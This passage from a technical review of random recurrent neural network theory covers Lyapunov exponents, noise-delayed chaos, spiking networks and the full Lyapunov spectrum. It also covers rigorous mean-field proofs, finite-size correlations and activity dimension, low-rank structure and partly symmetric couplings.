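In a network that keeps moving, the average product of slopes depends on the lag $\tau=t-t'$. Multiplied by $g^2$, it equals $1+V''(\Delta(\tau))$, where $V$ is the potential in which $\Delta$ moves like a particle and the primes on $V$ are derivatives with respect to $\Delta$. Substituting $k=e^{\lambda(t+t')}\psi(\tau)$ gives

$$-\psi''-V''(\Delta(\tau))\,\psi=\big(1-(1+\lambda)^2\big)\psi .$$

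This has the form of Schrödinger's equation for a quantum particle on a line, with the lag as its position, $-V''$ as its potential energy and $E=1-(1+\lambda)^2$ as its total energy. The lowest energy $E_0$ gives the fastest growth, so the maximal Lyapunov exponent is

$$\lambda=-1+\sqrt{1-E_0},$$

which is positive if $E_0<0$.

One can find the sign of $E_0$ without solving the equation. Differentiating $d^2\Delta/d\tau^2=-V'(\Delta)$ shows that $\psi=d\Delta/d\tau$ is a solution with $E=0$. This solution changes sign at $\tau=0$, where $\Delta$ has its peak. The lowest-energy solution of such an equation never changes sign, so $E_0$ must be negative. The decaying solution is therefore chaotic for every $g>1$.

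The periodic solutions also have energies below zero, which rules them out because a large network will not settle into a limit cycle that nearby trajectories leave exponentially fast. A chaotic state can persist even though its trajectories separate, because each copy still has the correlation function $\Delta(\tau)$ afterwards. Crisanti and Sompolinsky's formal criterion requires that the allowed energies not form a continuous band that reaches zero. The static and periodic solutions have such bands for $g>1$, whereas the decaying solution has only isolated energies at and below zero.

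Near the transition the equation has an exact solution. With $V\approx-\frac{\varepsilon^2}6\Delta^2+\frac16\Delta^4$ and $\Delta\approx\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sech}(\varepsilon\tau/\sqrt3)$, the potential energy is

$$-V''=\frac{\varepsilon^2}3-2\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\tau}{\sqrt3}\right).$$

In terms of $x=\varepsilon\tau/\sqrt3$ the equation becomes

$$-\frac{d^2\psi}{dx^2}+\big(1-6\,\mathrm{sech}^2x\big)\psi=\frac{3E}{\varepsilon^2}\,\psi .$$

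The function $\psi=\mathrm{sech}^2x$ never changes sign and solves it with $3E/\varepsilon^2=-3$. The lowest energy is therefore $E_0=-\varepsilon^2$, and

$$\lambda\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}2 .$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ this gives $\lambda=0.005$, so errors grow by a factor of $e$ in about 200 time constants. An error of one part in a million would need about 2,800 time constants to reach full size. The correlation function decays in about 20 time constants, so the network's activity changes completely many times before two nearly identical copies become noticeably different.

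The estimate is good only very close to the transition. Wang and Dai (2026), in *Full Lyapunov Spectra of Random Neural Networks, Part I*, solved the equation numerically at three gains:

| Gain $g$ | Estimate $\varepsilon^2/2$ | Computed $\lambda$ | Time for errors to grow by $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.0119 | 84 |
| 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.0467 | 21 |
| 2.5 | 1.125 | 0.176 | 5.7 |

The first term overestimates $\lambda$ by two thirds at $g=1.2$, so the true time at $g=1.1$ is probably somewhat longer than 200. At very high gain, Crisanti and Sompolinsky's formula gives $\lambda\approx1.43\ln g$, so the exponent keeps growing even though the decay time of the correlation levels off.

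### Input that delays chaos

The SCS model receives no external input, unlike real networks. In *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks*, Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias (2017) gave each neuron its own white noise and applied the two-copy test, with the same noise in both copies. Noise alone makes the correlation function decay, so a decaying correlation is no longer evidence of chaos. The network is chaotic if the two copies separate instead of converging to the same noisy path.

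White noise puts a kink in $\Delta(\tau)$ at zero lag, so $d\Delta/d\tau$ jumps there from positive to negative. Its absolute value is continuous, never changes sign and solves the Schrödinger equation with $E=0$ everywhere except possibly at $\tau=0$. It also solves the equation there if its slope is continuous, which requires the curvature of $\Delta$ just after zero lag to vanish. Zero is then the lowest energy, and the network is exactly at the onset of chaos. Since the curvature is $\Delta_0-\langle\phi^2\rangle$, the condition is

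$$\langle\phi(gh)^2\rangle=\Delta_0 .$$

Chaos begins when the input a neuron receives from the network has the same variance as the neuron's potential. An experimenter could in principle check this by recording the network's activity without disturbing it.

Chaos begins at a larger $g$ than one would expect from the network's stability at a single moment. If one linearises the equations at one instant, the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius $g\sqrt{\langle\phi'^2\rangle}$ around −1. Some disturbances grow if the radius exceeds 1, which is again the condition $1-g^2\langle\phi'^2\rangle<0$. With noise, this condition is necessary for chaos but not sufficient, because $1-g^2\langle\phi'^2\rangle$ is the lowest point of the potential energy and $E_0$ always lies above it. With a noise variance of 0.25 per unit of time (in the units $x=gh$), chaos begins at $g=1.48$. Simulations of 5,000 neurons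 agree closely with the predicted exponents.

Noise delays chaos in two ways. It increases the variance of the potentials, which moves neurons away from the steep part of tanh and lowers $\langle\phi'^2\rangle$. It also makes the unstable directions change faster, so a disturbance that starts to grow soon lies along a direction in which it shrinks. The second effect depends on how activity is correlated over time. In networks that update in discrete steps without a leak, these correlations do not affect the exponent. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* gives it as $\ln\big(g\sqrt{\langle\phi'^2\rangle}\big)$, so chaos in these networks begins exactly at the local instability.

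Between the two conditions, the continuous network amplifies disturbances at every moment but damps all of them in the long run. Schuecker and colleagues found that this regime is good for short-term memory. They measured how well a weighted sum of a few neurons' activities can reconstruct an earlier input, and the network's connections contributed most in this regime. The local amplification spreads the input to other neurons, and the long-run stability keeps small errors from obscuring it.

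*Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks* later extended the test to noise with its own correlation time, and the exponents agree closely with simulations. *High-dimensional dynamical systems* (2025) develops a method that needs less field theory, for models where several order parameters make the path integral unwieldy. Where there is no formula for the exponent, it calculates the distance between two copies from mean-field theory and fits an exponential to the result.

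### Chaos that starts abruptly

With tanh, chaos starts with zero strength at $g=1$. Pazó used the same Schrödinger equation to study networks whose response is steeper away from zero, with

$$\phi(x)=\tanh x+a\tanh^3x .$$

The third derivative at zero is $6a-2$, so chaos sets in abruptly when $a>1/3$. In an infinite network with $a=1$, chaos appears at $g\approx0.866$, with a Lyapunov exponent already well above zero. The silent state stays stable up to $g=1$, so between these two gains the starting state determines whether the network falls silent or becomes chaotic.

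Pazó tested this in a network of 4,000 neurons at $g=0.92$ by letting it run in the chaotic state and then multiplying all the potentials by the same factor. Activity died out if the factor was below about 0.48, and chaos returned otherwise. Close to this threshold, the network first lingered near a weaker chaotic state that separates the two outcomes. So the two-copy theory still gives the right exponent, but the stability of the silent state no longer indicates where chaos begins.

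### Networks of spiking neurons

Real neurons communicate by brief spikes. Harish and Hansel (2015) asked whether networks of such neurons have the same transition in *Asynchronous Rate Chaos in Spiking Neuronal Circuits*. They began with inhibitory neurons, each receiving about $K$ random inputs and a constant excitatory drive. If the synapses are slow, each one averages over many spikes, and the network approximately obeys an equation like that of the SCS model. The equation's time constant is that of the synapses, and its response function $f$ gives the firing rate, which cannot be negative.

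Below the transition the neurons have constant but unequal inputs instead of being silent. Chaos begins when

$$J_0^2\,\langle f'^2\rangle=1,$$

where $J_0$ sets the coupling strength and the average runs over these constant inputs. This is the two-copy condition once more, although Harish and Hansel checked for chaos by simulation and did not calculate the exponent from theory. For a smooth sigmoid response in networks of 32,000 neurons, the measured exponent changed sign close to the predicted line. The decorrelation time diverges more slowly than in the SCS model, like $\delta^{-1/2}$ at a distance $\delta$ above the transition.

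The theory fails for one standard model of spiking, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which accumulates input that leaks away over time and fires at a threshold. Its response function is so steep at threshold that $\langle f'^2\rangle$ is infinite, so chaos should appear at any coupling strength. But in simulations with weak coupling, most networks of 40,000 neurons settled at a fixed point. The infinite average comes from neurons almost exactly at threshold, and Harish and Hansel explain that these are too rare to matter in a network of any practical size.

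At stronger coupling the slow-synapse approximation works well. At typical firing rates, the spiking network fluctuates much like the simpler equation, even with synaptic time constants of about 20 milliseconds. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, Kadmon and Sompolinsky similarly found in 2015 that integrate-and-fire networks can become chaotic if their synapses are slow compared with the average time between spikes. They also found the SCS transition in networks of several populations with diluted connections, under some conditions on the response function.

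Some researchers doubted that spiking networks have this transition, because the correlation time does not peak where the simpler equation becomes unstable. The results of Schuecker and colleagues suggest that we should not expect a peak there. Spikes act partly like noise. In a noisy network, chaos begins after the local instability, and the correlation time peaks later still, inside the chaotic regime.

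Spikes can also produce irregular activity that the two-copy test would miss, because the test covers only infinitesimal differences. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* describes this as "stable chaos", in which tiny disturbances die out but removing a single spike sends the network along a different path.

### All the other exponents

The maximal exponent describes only the fastest-growing disturbance. A network of $N$ neurons has $N$ Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction, which together form its Lyapunov spectrum. In 1988 Sompolinsky and colleagues argued that the number of positive exponents should be proportional to $N$, but they left calculating the whole spectrum as an open problem.

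Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, computed the Lyapunov spectrum numerically. They followed a set of perpendicular disturbances along a trajectory and averaged their growth rates, making the disturbances perpendicular again at regular intervals so that they did not all turn towards the fastest-growing direction. The shape of the spectrum did not depend on the size of the network, which supports the 1988 argument. This kind of chaos, in which the number of unstable directions grows in proportion to the size of the system, is called extensive.

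The exponents average −1 at every gain because neurons have no couplings to themselves, so only the leak affects how fast volumes in the space of network states shrink. In a large network the exponents are symmetric about this average, so an exponent of 0.1 is paired with one at −2.1.

The spectrum also gives an estimate of the dimension of the attractor, the set of states that the network keeps visiting. A small $k$-dimensional volume grows as long as the sum of the $k$ largest exponents is positive, and the dimension is roughly the $k$ at which this sum reaches zero. Engelken and colleagues found that the dimension never exceeds about a tenth of $N$ and eventually declines as the gain increases. Pairs of neurons are nearly uncorrelated, yet the network's activity occupies only a small part of the available space. Input that varies over time can reduce the dimension much further.

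In October 2026 David Clark derived the full spectrum for large $N$ in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*. To find how many exponents lie below a chosen value $s$, he subtracts $s$ from every growth rate and counts the disturbances that then decay. To separate these from the growing ones, he follows decaying disturbances forward in time and growing ones backward, then adds one neuron to the network as in the cavity method.

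In the ordinary theory, a neuron's influence on itself vanishes when couplings are independent, because a signal leaves through one set of couplings and returns through another. Here a disturbance can leave forward in time and return backward in time through the same couplings. These contributions contain squares of the couplings, so they add up instead of cancelling, and the one-neuron equation needs two feedback terms. Its solutions agree closely with simulations of 4,096 neurons and confirm that the chaos is extensive. Clark had thought the problem intractable until the AI model GPT-6 Astra produced a first derivation in 100 minutes. He then worked with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to find a simpler derivation. The derivation assumes that one can exchange two limits, which a rigorous proof would have to justify.

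Wang and Dai independently obtained overlapping results in the same month, with the help of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. They also showed how much the timing of activity matters. They put slopes $\phi'(gh(t))$ with the statistics of the mean-field theory at $g=1.3$ into the equation for small disturbances, then replayed the slopes three times as fast. The speed-up left the distribution of slopes at any one moment unchanged, but in systems of 4,096 neurons it reduced the average number of positive exponents from 10 to 2.5. The maximal exponent depends only on the correlation of the slopes at two times, while the rest of the spectrum depends on their complete histories. How the positive exponents are distributed just above the onset of chaos is still unknown.

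## Proofs of the mean-field equations and corrections for finite networks, from 1995

The one-neuron equation for the SCS network rests on the assumption that the activities of different neurons are nearly independent of each other and of the couplings. Simulations support this assumption, but the physicists who used it in 1988 did not prove it. Mathematicians have since proved it for several related models, under conditions that exclude much of what physicists use the equation for. Even where the equation is exact for an infinite network, neurons in a finite network are weakly correlated, and these correlations affect collective properties that a one-neuron theory cannot describe.

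### Near independence as a hypothesis

Geman and Hwang (1982), in *A Chaos Hypothesis for Some Large Systems of Random Equations*, proposed that the components of a large, weakly coupled random system behave as if they were independent. (They use "chaos" in the same sense as Amari.) One of their examples is the linear system

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\alpha x_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}x_j,\qquad x_i(0)=1,$$

with independent couplings of mean zero and variance $1/N$. If the $x_j$ are independent of each other and of the couplings, the average $r(t,s)$ of $x_i(t)x_i(s)$ obeys

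$$\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial t}-\alpha\Big)\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial s}-\alpha\Big)r=r,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad r(t,s)=e^{\alpha(t+s)}\sum_{k=0}^\infty\frac{(ts)^k}{(k!)^2}.$$

Geman and Hwang proved that this is correct for large $N$. The variance of $x_i$ decays to zero if $\alpha\leq-1$ and grows without limit otherwise. Small deviations from silence in the SCS model obey the same equation with $\alpha=-1/g$, if time is measured in units of $1/g$, so the boundary is the familiar $g=1$. At long times, $r(t,s)/\sqrt{r(t,t)\,r(s,s)}$ tends to $\exp[-(\sqrt t-\sqrt s)^2]$, the aging formula that Stariolo and Metz found in 2025 for the spherical model at zero temperature.

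Proving near independence is difficult because the same $N^2$ frozen couplings determine every $x_i$. For a linear system, one can write the solution as a series in powers of the coupling matrix and work out which terms remain at large $N$. Even then, a proof can cover a smaller range of coupling variances than the prediction. For the system $x_i=1+\sum_jJ_{ij}x_j$ with couplings of variance $\sigma^2/N$, the hypothesis predicts that $x_i$ has variance $\sigma^2/(1-\sigma^2)$, which makes sense for any $\sigma^2<1$. Geman and Hwang's proof requires $\sigma^2<1/4$, though their simulations also agreed with the prediction at $\sigma^2=1/3$.

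They found no general method, and the series cannot be used with a nonlinear response such as tanh. Geman (1982), in *Almost sure stable oscillations in a large system of randomly coupled equations*, used a law of large numbers to reduce some large systems to a few "prototype" equations. That law applies when the random part of each input averages out, but in the SCS model it does not average out.

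### Fixing the paths before drawing the couplings

The first proof of the mean-field equations for a nonlinear system with couplings of variance $1/N$ came in 1995 and covered soft spins with thermal noise and independent Gaussian couplings. Ben Arous and Guionnet (1997) adapted their method to symmetric couplings in *Symmetric Langevin spin glass dynamics*. Moynot and Samuelides (2002) applied it to noisy neurons that update in discrete steps in *Large deviations and mean-field theory for asymmetric random recurrent neural networks*. The review *Random Recurrent Neural Networks Dynamics* explains the argument for this discrete-time case.

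The argument starts with the couplings removed, so each neuron is driven only by its own noise and the $N$ paths are independent samples from a known distribution $P$. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of paths found in the population, regardless of which neuron followed which. A standard theorem gives the probability of finding a particular $\mu$ as roughly $e^{-NI(\mu)}$, where $I(\mu)$, the relative entropy, is zero if $\mu=P$ and positive otherwise.

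Next, put the couplings back but keep the paths fixed. For given paths, the input $\sum_jJ_{ij}S_j$ is a sum of Gaussian couplings multiplied by known numbers, so over the draw of the couplings it is exactly Gaussian. Different neurons use different rows of the coupling matrix, so their inputs are exactly independent. The covariance of the inputs depends on the paths only through $\mu$. Averaging over the couplings therefore multiplies the probability of the paths by a factor of the form $e^{N\Gamma(\mu)}$, and

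$$\text{probability of }\mu\;\approx\;e^{-NH(\mu)},\qquad H(\mu)=I(\mu)-\Gamma(\mu).$$

The function $H$ is zero only for the distribution that solves the mean-field equation, so any other behavior of the population becomes exponentially unlikely as $N$ grows. Results of this kind are called large-deviation principles. The physicists' derivation assumes that the activities are independent of the couplings. This proof doesn't need that assumption because it fixes the paths first.

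The proof needs noise because it compares the probability of a path with and without couplings, and an uncoupled neuron without noise has only one possible path from each starting state. The noise can be arbitrarily weak but not zero, so the theorem does not strictly cover the SCS model, which has no noise. Moynot and Samuelides thought the equations might still hold without noise.

The proof also covers only a fixed span of time as $N$ goes to infinity, so it does not cover the steady states and Lyapunov exponents of the physicists' theory. Over a fixed span the solution is unique, because each time step follows from the earlier ones. The infinitely many solutions of the SCS equation appear only when one assumes a steady state and ignores the network's initial state.

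Symmetric couplings are much harder because $J_{ij}$ appears in the inputs to both neuron $i$ and neuron $j$, so the rows are no longer independent. Ben Arous and Guionnet obtained only an upper bound on the probabilities, though this is enough to prove convergence. They also needed $2\beta^2A^2T<1$, where the spins stay between $-A$ and $A$, $\beta$ is the inverse temperature and $T$ is the time span. With $A=\beta=1$, the proof covers less than half a unit of time, which is far too short to study freezing or aging.

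### One network or an average over networks

For independent couplings, Moynot and Samuelides also proved propagation of chaos, meaning that any fixed number of neurons become independent as $N$ grows. This result holds on average over the couplings. They proved that averages over the whole population converge for almost every draw of the couplings. But this does not imply that two particular neurons become independent in a given network, because the argument for independence relies on all neurons being interchangeable, which they are not once the couplings are fixed.

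According to Touboul, this question is still open for neural networks with a nonlinear response, even with Gaussian couplings. For spin glasses, where the interaction is linear in the spins, *Quantitative propagation of chaos and universality for Langevin spin glass* (2026) proved independence for fixed couplings that need not be Gaussian. Averages involving $k$ spins differ from the prediction by at most order $\sqrt{k/N}$, except with small probability.

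### Couplings that are not Gaussian

Geman conjectured that the limit is the same for all coupling distributions with the same mean and variance. Moynot and Samuelides proved this in discrete time for couplings whose tails are no heavier than Gaussian. Their condition allows couplings of ±1 (suitably scaled) and networks missing a random fraction of their connections. But their estimates diverge as the time step shrinks to zero. Dembo, Lubetzky and Zeitouni treated continuous time in 2019, but only for linear interactions.

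In October 2026 Touboul proved the conjecture for nonlinear networks in continuous time, again with noise and with couplings whose distribution has tails no heavier than Gaussian. In the large-deviation argument, the probability of a set of paths is a product with one factor for each row of couplings. Touboul replaced the Gaussian couplings in a row with non-Gaussian ones, one at a time, and showed that the total change is too small to affect the limit. The proof averages over the couplings and covers any fixed time span.

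The guaranteed rate of convergence is very slow. The probability of a noticeable deviation from the limit is at most a constant divided by $\log N$, so going from a thousand neurons to a million only halves the bound. Convergence was much faster in Touboul's simulations, where the error in the correlation function fell like $1/\sqrt N$.

The simulations also suggest that the condition on the tails is stricter than necessary. Touboul tried couplings for which the probability of a value above $x$ falls only as $x^{-5/2}$, so the variance is finite but the fourth moment is infinite. In a network of 8,000 neurons, the largest coupling was about 19, compared with a typical size of about 0.01. The network still approached the predicted limit, but more slowly. Touboul warns that such rare, strong couplings may affect long-term stability and the transition to chaos, and results for a fixed time span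 cannot rule this out.

### A closed equation for the spherical model

A mean-field equation can be awkward to use even after it is proven, because it involves a function of two times whose whole history a computer must store. MacLaurin and Vilanova (2025), in *An Autonomous Spectral Representation for Fully Asymmetric Spherical Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Dynamics*, removed this difficulty for the spherical model with independent Gaussian couplings. They first proved that the one-spin equation is correct for this model.

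In that equation, the random field on the spin is Gaussian and has the same covariance as the spin itself. MacLaurin and Vilanova therefore imagined an endless chain of copies, each of which takes the path of the previous copy as its field. Every copy has the right statistics, and a Fourier transform along the chain separates the problem into one equation for each angle $\theta$. At temperature $T$ and without outside input, their system reduces to

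$$\frac{dK_\theta}{dt}=2\big(\cos\theta-A-T\big)K_\theta+2T,\qquad A(t)=\frac1{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}K_\theta(t)\cos\theta\,d\theta,$$

with $K_\theta(0)=1$. The quantity $A$ is the average product of a spin and its field, and $A+T$ is the restoring force that keeps the spins on the sphere. Setting the derivative to zero gives $A+T=\sqrt{1+T^2}$, which is the decay rate of the response that Garcés and Levis found for the steady state. But the new equation also describes how the system gets there, and at each moment it needs only the current values of $K_\theta$ (256 angles in the authors' calculations).

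MacLaurin and Vilanova also added a fixed random signal that pushes the spins in one direction, and obtained a similar equation for the overlap of the spins with the signal. The method works because the spherical model's single-spin equation is linear. In the SCS model the field has the covariance of $\tanh(gh)$. Since $\tanh(gh)$ is not Gaussian, one copy's activity cannot serve directly as the next copy's field.

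### Small correlations and the dimension of activity

The correlation between two neurons in a network of $N$ is of order $1/\sqrt N$. The one-neuron theory can leave this out because it has no effect on a single neuron in a large network. But there are about $N^2$ pairs, and their contributions add up for some collective properties.

One such property is the dimension of the activity. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$ be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix $C_{ij}$, the average of $S_iS_j$ over time. The participation ratio

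$$D=\frac{\big(\sum_k\lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

equals $d$ if the activity varies equally in $d$ directions and not at all in the others. The sum of the eigenvalues is $NC(0)$, where $C(0)$ is the variance of one neuron's activity. The sum of their squares is the sum of all the squared entries of the matrix, to which the $N$ diagonal entries contribute $NC(0)^2$ and the other entries contribute about $N^2$ terms of order $1/N$. Both contributions are proportional to $N$, so

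$$\frac DN=\frac{C(0)^2}{C(0)^2+\psi},\qquad \psi=N\,\overline{C_{ij}^2}\quad(i\neq j).$$

Clark, Abbott and Litwin-Kumar (2022), in *Dimension of Activity in Random Neural Networks*, calculated $\psi$ by adding two neurons to the network, where the ordinary cavity method adds one. The two become correlated because they receive input from the same neurons, because they may be directly connected, and because the activity that one sends into the network eventually reaches the other. For independent couplings, the result in terms of frequencies is

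$$\psi(\omega_1,\omega_2)=\left[\frac1{|1-R(\omega_1)R(\omega_2)|^2}-1\right]C(\omega_1)\,C(\omega_2),$$

where $R$ and $C$ are the response and correlation functions of the one-neuron theory. Integrating over both frequencies gives the $\psi$ in the formula for $D$.

The dimension is proportional to $N$ but much smaller than $N$. It rises with the gain and levels off at 12.6% of $N$ for the activities $S_i$ and 6.02% for the potentials $h_i$. At the 12.6% limit, the typical correlation coefficient between two neurons is about $2.6/\sqrt N$. In a network of 10,000 neurons, correlations of only about 0.026 thus reduce the dimension from 10,000 to about 1,260.

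Just above the transition, at $g=1+\varepsilon$, $D/N\approx\varepsilon^3/4.27$. For 10,000 neurons at $g=1.1$, this gives a dimension of about 2, even though the silent state has about 160 unstable directions, so most of the activity lies along a few of them. These collective patterns also change slowly. Pairwise correlations last for a time of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, while the activity of a single neuron stays correlated with itself for a time of order $1/\varepsilon$.

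The participation ratio measures the dimension of a flat subspace, so it depends on which variables one records. *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) finds that its values for inputs and outputs agree only in linear networks. The attractor dimension obtained from the Lyapunov exponents does not depend on this choice, but it is hard to measure in a brain.

Neuroscientists often find low-dimensional activity in recordings. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) argues that dimension alone cannot distinguish random from structured wiring. Random networks have the same dimension as the data once the theory allows for the limited length of real recordings.

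### A linear network with the same covariances

The two-neuron theory gives the typical size of a correlation, but not which pairs of neurons are correlated. In 2025 Shen and Hu proposed a formula for the whole covariance matrix of a network with given couplings $J$:

$$\mathbf C(\omega)\approx\big(1-|R(\omega)|^2\big)\,C(\omega)\,\mathbf M\mathbf M^\dagger,\qquad \mathbf M=\big(\mathbf I-R(\omega)J\big)^{-1}.$$

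This is the covariance matrix of a linear network that has the same couplings and receives independent noise at each neuron. Clark (2026) derived the formula for independent couplings in *Linear equivalence of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* by splitting each neuron's activity into a linear response to its input and a remainder. The remainders of different neurons are much less correlated than their activities, so they act like independent noise. The covariances between different neurons are of order $1/\sqrt N$, and the formula's typical error is of order $1/N$. Simulations of the SCS model at $g=2.5$ confirm that the formula becomes more accurate for individual entries as the network grows.

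The equivalent linear network is stable. Its effective gain is $g\langle\phi'\rangle$, which at $g=2$ is about 0.97, just below the value of 1 at which a linear network becomes unstable. Noise along directions whose eigenvalues are close to 1 is therefore amplified nearly 40 times at low frequencies, and noise in most other directions much less. This is one explanation for why chaotic activity is slow and concentrated in relatively few dimensions.

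*Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* stresses that the match covers only the covariance matrix. Only the nonlinear network is chaotic, so an experimenter who measured just covariances could not tell whether a network was producing its own fluctuations or passing on external noise.

### Cell types and low-rank couplings

All these results assume that the couplings have no structure beyond their mean and variance. The simplest departure is a network with several types of neuron, such as excitatory and inhibitory ones. Suppose that a fraction $p_b$ of the neurons is of type $b$, and that couplings from type $b$ to type $a$ have mean $\bar J_{ab}/N$ and variance $\sigma_{ab}^2/N$. The central limit argument then gives one equation for each type:

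$$\frac{dh_a}{dt}=-h_a+\sum_bp_b\bar J_{ab}\,m_b(t)+\eta_a(t),\qquad m_b(t)=\langle\phi(gh_b(t))\rangle,$$

$$\langle\eta_a(t)\eta_a(t')\rangle=\sum_bp_b\sigma_{ab}^2\,C_b(t,t').$$

The additional unknowns are the average activities $m_b$, which can change over time. *Mean-field equations reveal synchronization in a 2-populations neural network model* (Daucé, Moynot and colleagues, 1999) used equations of this kind for a network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Such a network can be chaotic while its statistics vary periodically, a state that *Random Recurrent Neural Networks Dynamics* calls cyclo-stationary chaos.

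When neurons share a rhythm, the dimension $D$ stays bounded as $N$ grows, because correlations between neurons no longer shrink. If the rhythm accounts for a fraction $f$ of every neuron's variance, one eigenvalue is about $f$ times the sum of all the eigenvalues, and $D$ approaches $1/f^2$, which is 100 for $f=0.1$.

Cell types are a special case of low-rank structure. In 2018 Francesca Mastrogiuseppe and Srdjan Ostojic studied networks with couplings $J_{ij}+m_in_j/N$, where $J_{ij}$ is random as before and $m$ and $n$ are fixed patterns over the neurons. With 10,000 neurons, a structured term is about 0.0001 and a random coupling about 0.01. But the structured terms can all push in the same direction, so they can still affect the activity. The one-neuron equation becomes

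$$\frac{dh}{dt}=-h+m\,\kappa(t)+\eta(t),\qquad \kappa(t)=\langle n\,\phi(gh(t))\rangle,$$

where the average now also runs over the values of $m$ and $n$. The new unknown $\kappa$ is the overlap of the activity with the pattern $n$, and a structured part of higher rank adds one such overlap for each pair of patterns.

If $m$ and $n$ are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $s$, a constant overlap must satisfy $\kappa=s\,g\langle\phi'\rangle\,\kappa$. A small overlap grows if $s\,g\langle\phi'\rangle>1$, until saturation lowers the average slope enough that $s\,g\langle\phi'\rangle=1$. This growth requires $s>1.25$ in a silent network with $g=0.8$ and $s>1.03$ in a chaotic one with $g=2$. Above the threshold, each neuron has a steady average activity set by $m_i$, with or without chaotic fluctuations around it. Clark's linear equivalence extends to networks whose neurons have different average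 activities, provided the averages are subtracted before calculating the covariances.

These equations assume that the patterns are independent of the random couplings. Clark and colleagues note that training sometimes adds a low-rank part to an initially random network. Training adjusts this part to the existing couplings, so the two are generally correlated. The random part of a neuron's input can then have a nonzero average, which requires another term in the equation.

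## Partly symmetric couplings between aging and chaos, from 1997

At high gain, a large random network with symmetric couplings (symmetry parameter $\rho=1$) has an energy function and ages, moving ever more slowly towards rest, while one with independent couplings ($\rho=0$) is chaotic and never slows down. Cortical networks probably lie in between. Martí, Brunel and Ostojic (2017), in *Correlations between synapses in pairs of neurons slow down dynamics*, estimated $\rho\approx0.5$ from other groups' recordings of neighbouring excitatory cells. Two such cells connect in both directions about four times as often as expected by chance, and the synapses in these pairs are stronger than average. *Topological Origin of the Diversity of Timescales in Recurrent Neural Circuits* reports weaker symmetry in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The correlation between having a connection in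 one direction and having one in the other is about 0.20 there, compared with the 0.39 or so implied by the figures behind the 2017 estimate.

A 1997 paper showed that whether slight asymmetry ends glassy behavior depends on the kind of minima the energy has and on where the system starts. The 1987 calculation for the spherical model had suggested that any asymmetry ends it. If that were true in general, the theory of aging would barely apply to real neural networks.

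### Feedback and the onset of activity

For $\rho\neq0$ the one-neuron equation of the SCS model regains the memory term of spin-glass theory, through which a neuron's past activity feeds back to it:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=-h+\rho\int_0^tR(t,t')\,\phi(gh(t'))\,dt'+\eta(t),\qquad \langle\eta(t)\eta(t')\rangle=C(t,t').$$

The memory term contains the tanh of the neuron's own past, so $h$ is no longer Gaussian and the theory does not reduce to one equation for the correlation. Zou and Huang solve the equations iteratively. They start with trial functions $C$ and $R$, draw many noise paths with covariance $C$, solve the one-neuron equation for each path, and compute a new $C$ and $R$ from the results, repeating until the functions stop changing. The solution agrees closely with simulations at $\rho=0.5$, $g=0.2$ and weak external noise, but this value of $g$ is far below the onset of chaos.

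The onset itself needs no computer. Suppose a neuron has a small constant activity $S\approx gh$, and let $\chi$ be the total response to a steady push. Then $h=\rho\chi S+\eta$, which gives

$$S=\chi\,\eta,\qquad \chi=\frac{g}{1-\rho g\chi}.$$

The variance of $\eta$ must equal that of $S$, so activity can persist only if $\chi=1$, which means

$$g=\frac1{1+\rho}.$$

The eigenvalues of the coupling matrix give the same threshold. In 1988 Hans-Jürgen Sommers and colleagues found that for large $N$ they evenly fill an ellipse in the complex plane, a result known as the elliptic law. The ellipse extends to $\pm(1+\rho)$ along the real axis and $\pm(1-\rho)$ along the imaginary axis. At $\rho=0$ it is a disc, and as $\rho$ approaches 1 it flattens into the interval from −2 to 2. The fastest-growing deviation from silence grows at the rate $g(1+\rho)-1$, so the silent state becomes unstable at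 $g=1$ for independent couplings, at $g=2/3$ for $\rho=0.5$ and at $g=1/2$ for symmetric couplings. Sherf, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Complexity and dynamics of partially symmetric random neural networks* that below this threshold a large network has no fixed point other than silence.

Raising $\rho$ at fixed $g$ makes the couplings more symmetric, but it also lowers the threshold and so takes the network further above it. Keeping $g(1+\rho)$ constant separates the two effects.

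Martí and colleagues made this separation for a quiet network driven by weak noise. Let $\delta=1-g(1+\rho)$ be the distance from the threshold. For small $\delta$ the correlation function eventually decays with the time constant

$$\tau=\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\,\frac1{\sqrt{2\delta-\delta^2}} .$$

At $\delta=0.05$ this is 3.2 neuron time constants for independent couplings and 9.6 for $\rho=0.5$. Flattening the ellipse moves eigenvalues towards the real axis, so slow fluctuations make up more of the activity and fast oscillations make up less.

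### Interrupted aging

Cugliandolo and colleagues responded to the 1987 result using the spherical $p$-spin model with $p=3$, in which spins interact in groups of three. They made the forces partly asymmetric (their $\alpha$ is $\rho$ here).

From a random start at $\rho=0.96$ and $T=0.2$, the system at first ages like the symmetric model, with correlations that last longer the older it gets. Aging eventually stops, and $C$ then depends only on the time difference and decays to zero, so the system does not freeze. The closer $\rho$ is to 1, the longer it takes for aging to stop. Cugliandolo and colleagues found no value of $\rho$ below 1 at which aging goes on forever, although they could not rule one out very close to 1.

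This agrees with the 1987 result. But they also started the system in a low-energy configuration typical of a symmetric system in equilibrium at low temperature. At $T=0.1$, the correlation with the starting state decayed to zero if $\rho$ was below about 0.86. For larger $\rho$ it levelled off at a positive value, and an infinite system would stay trapped forever.

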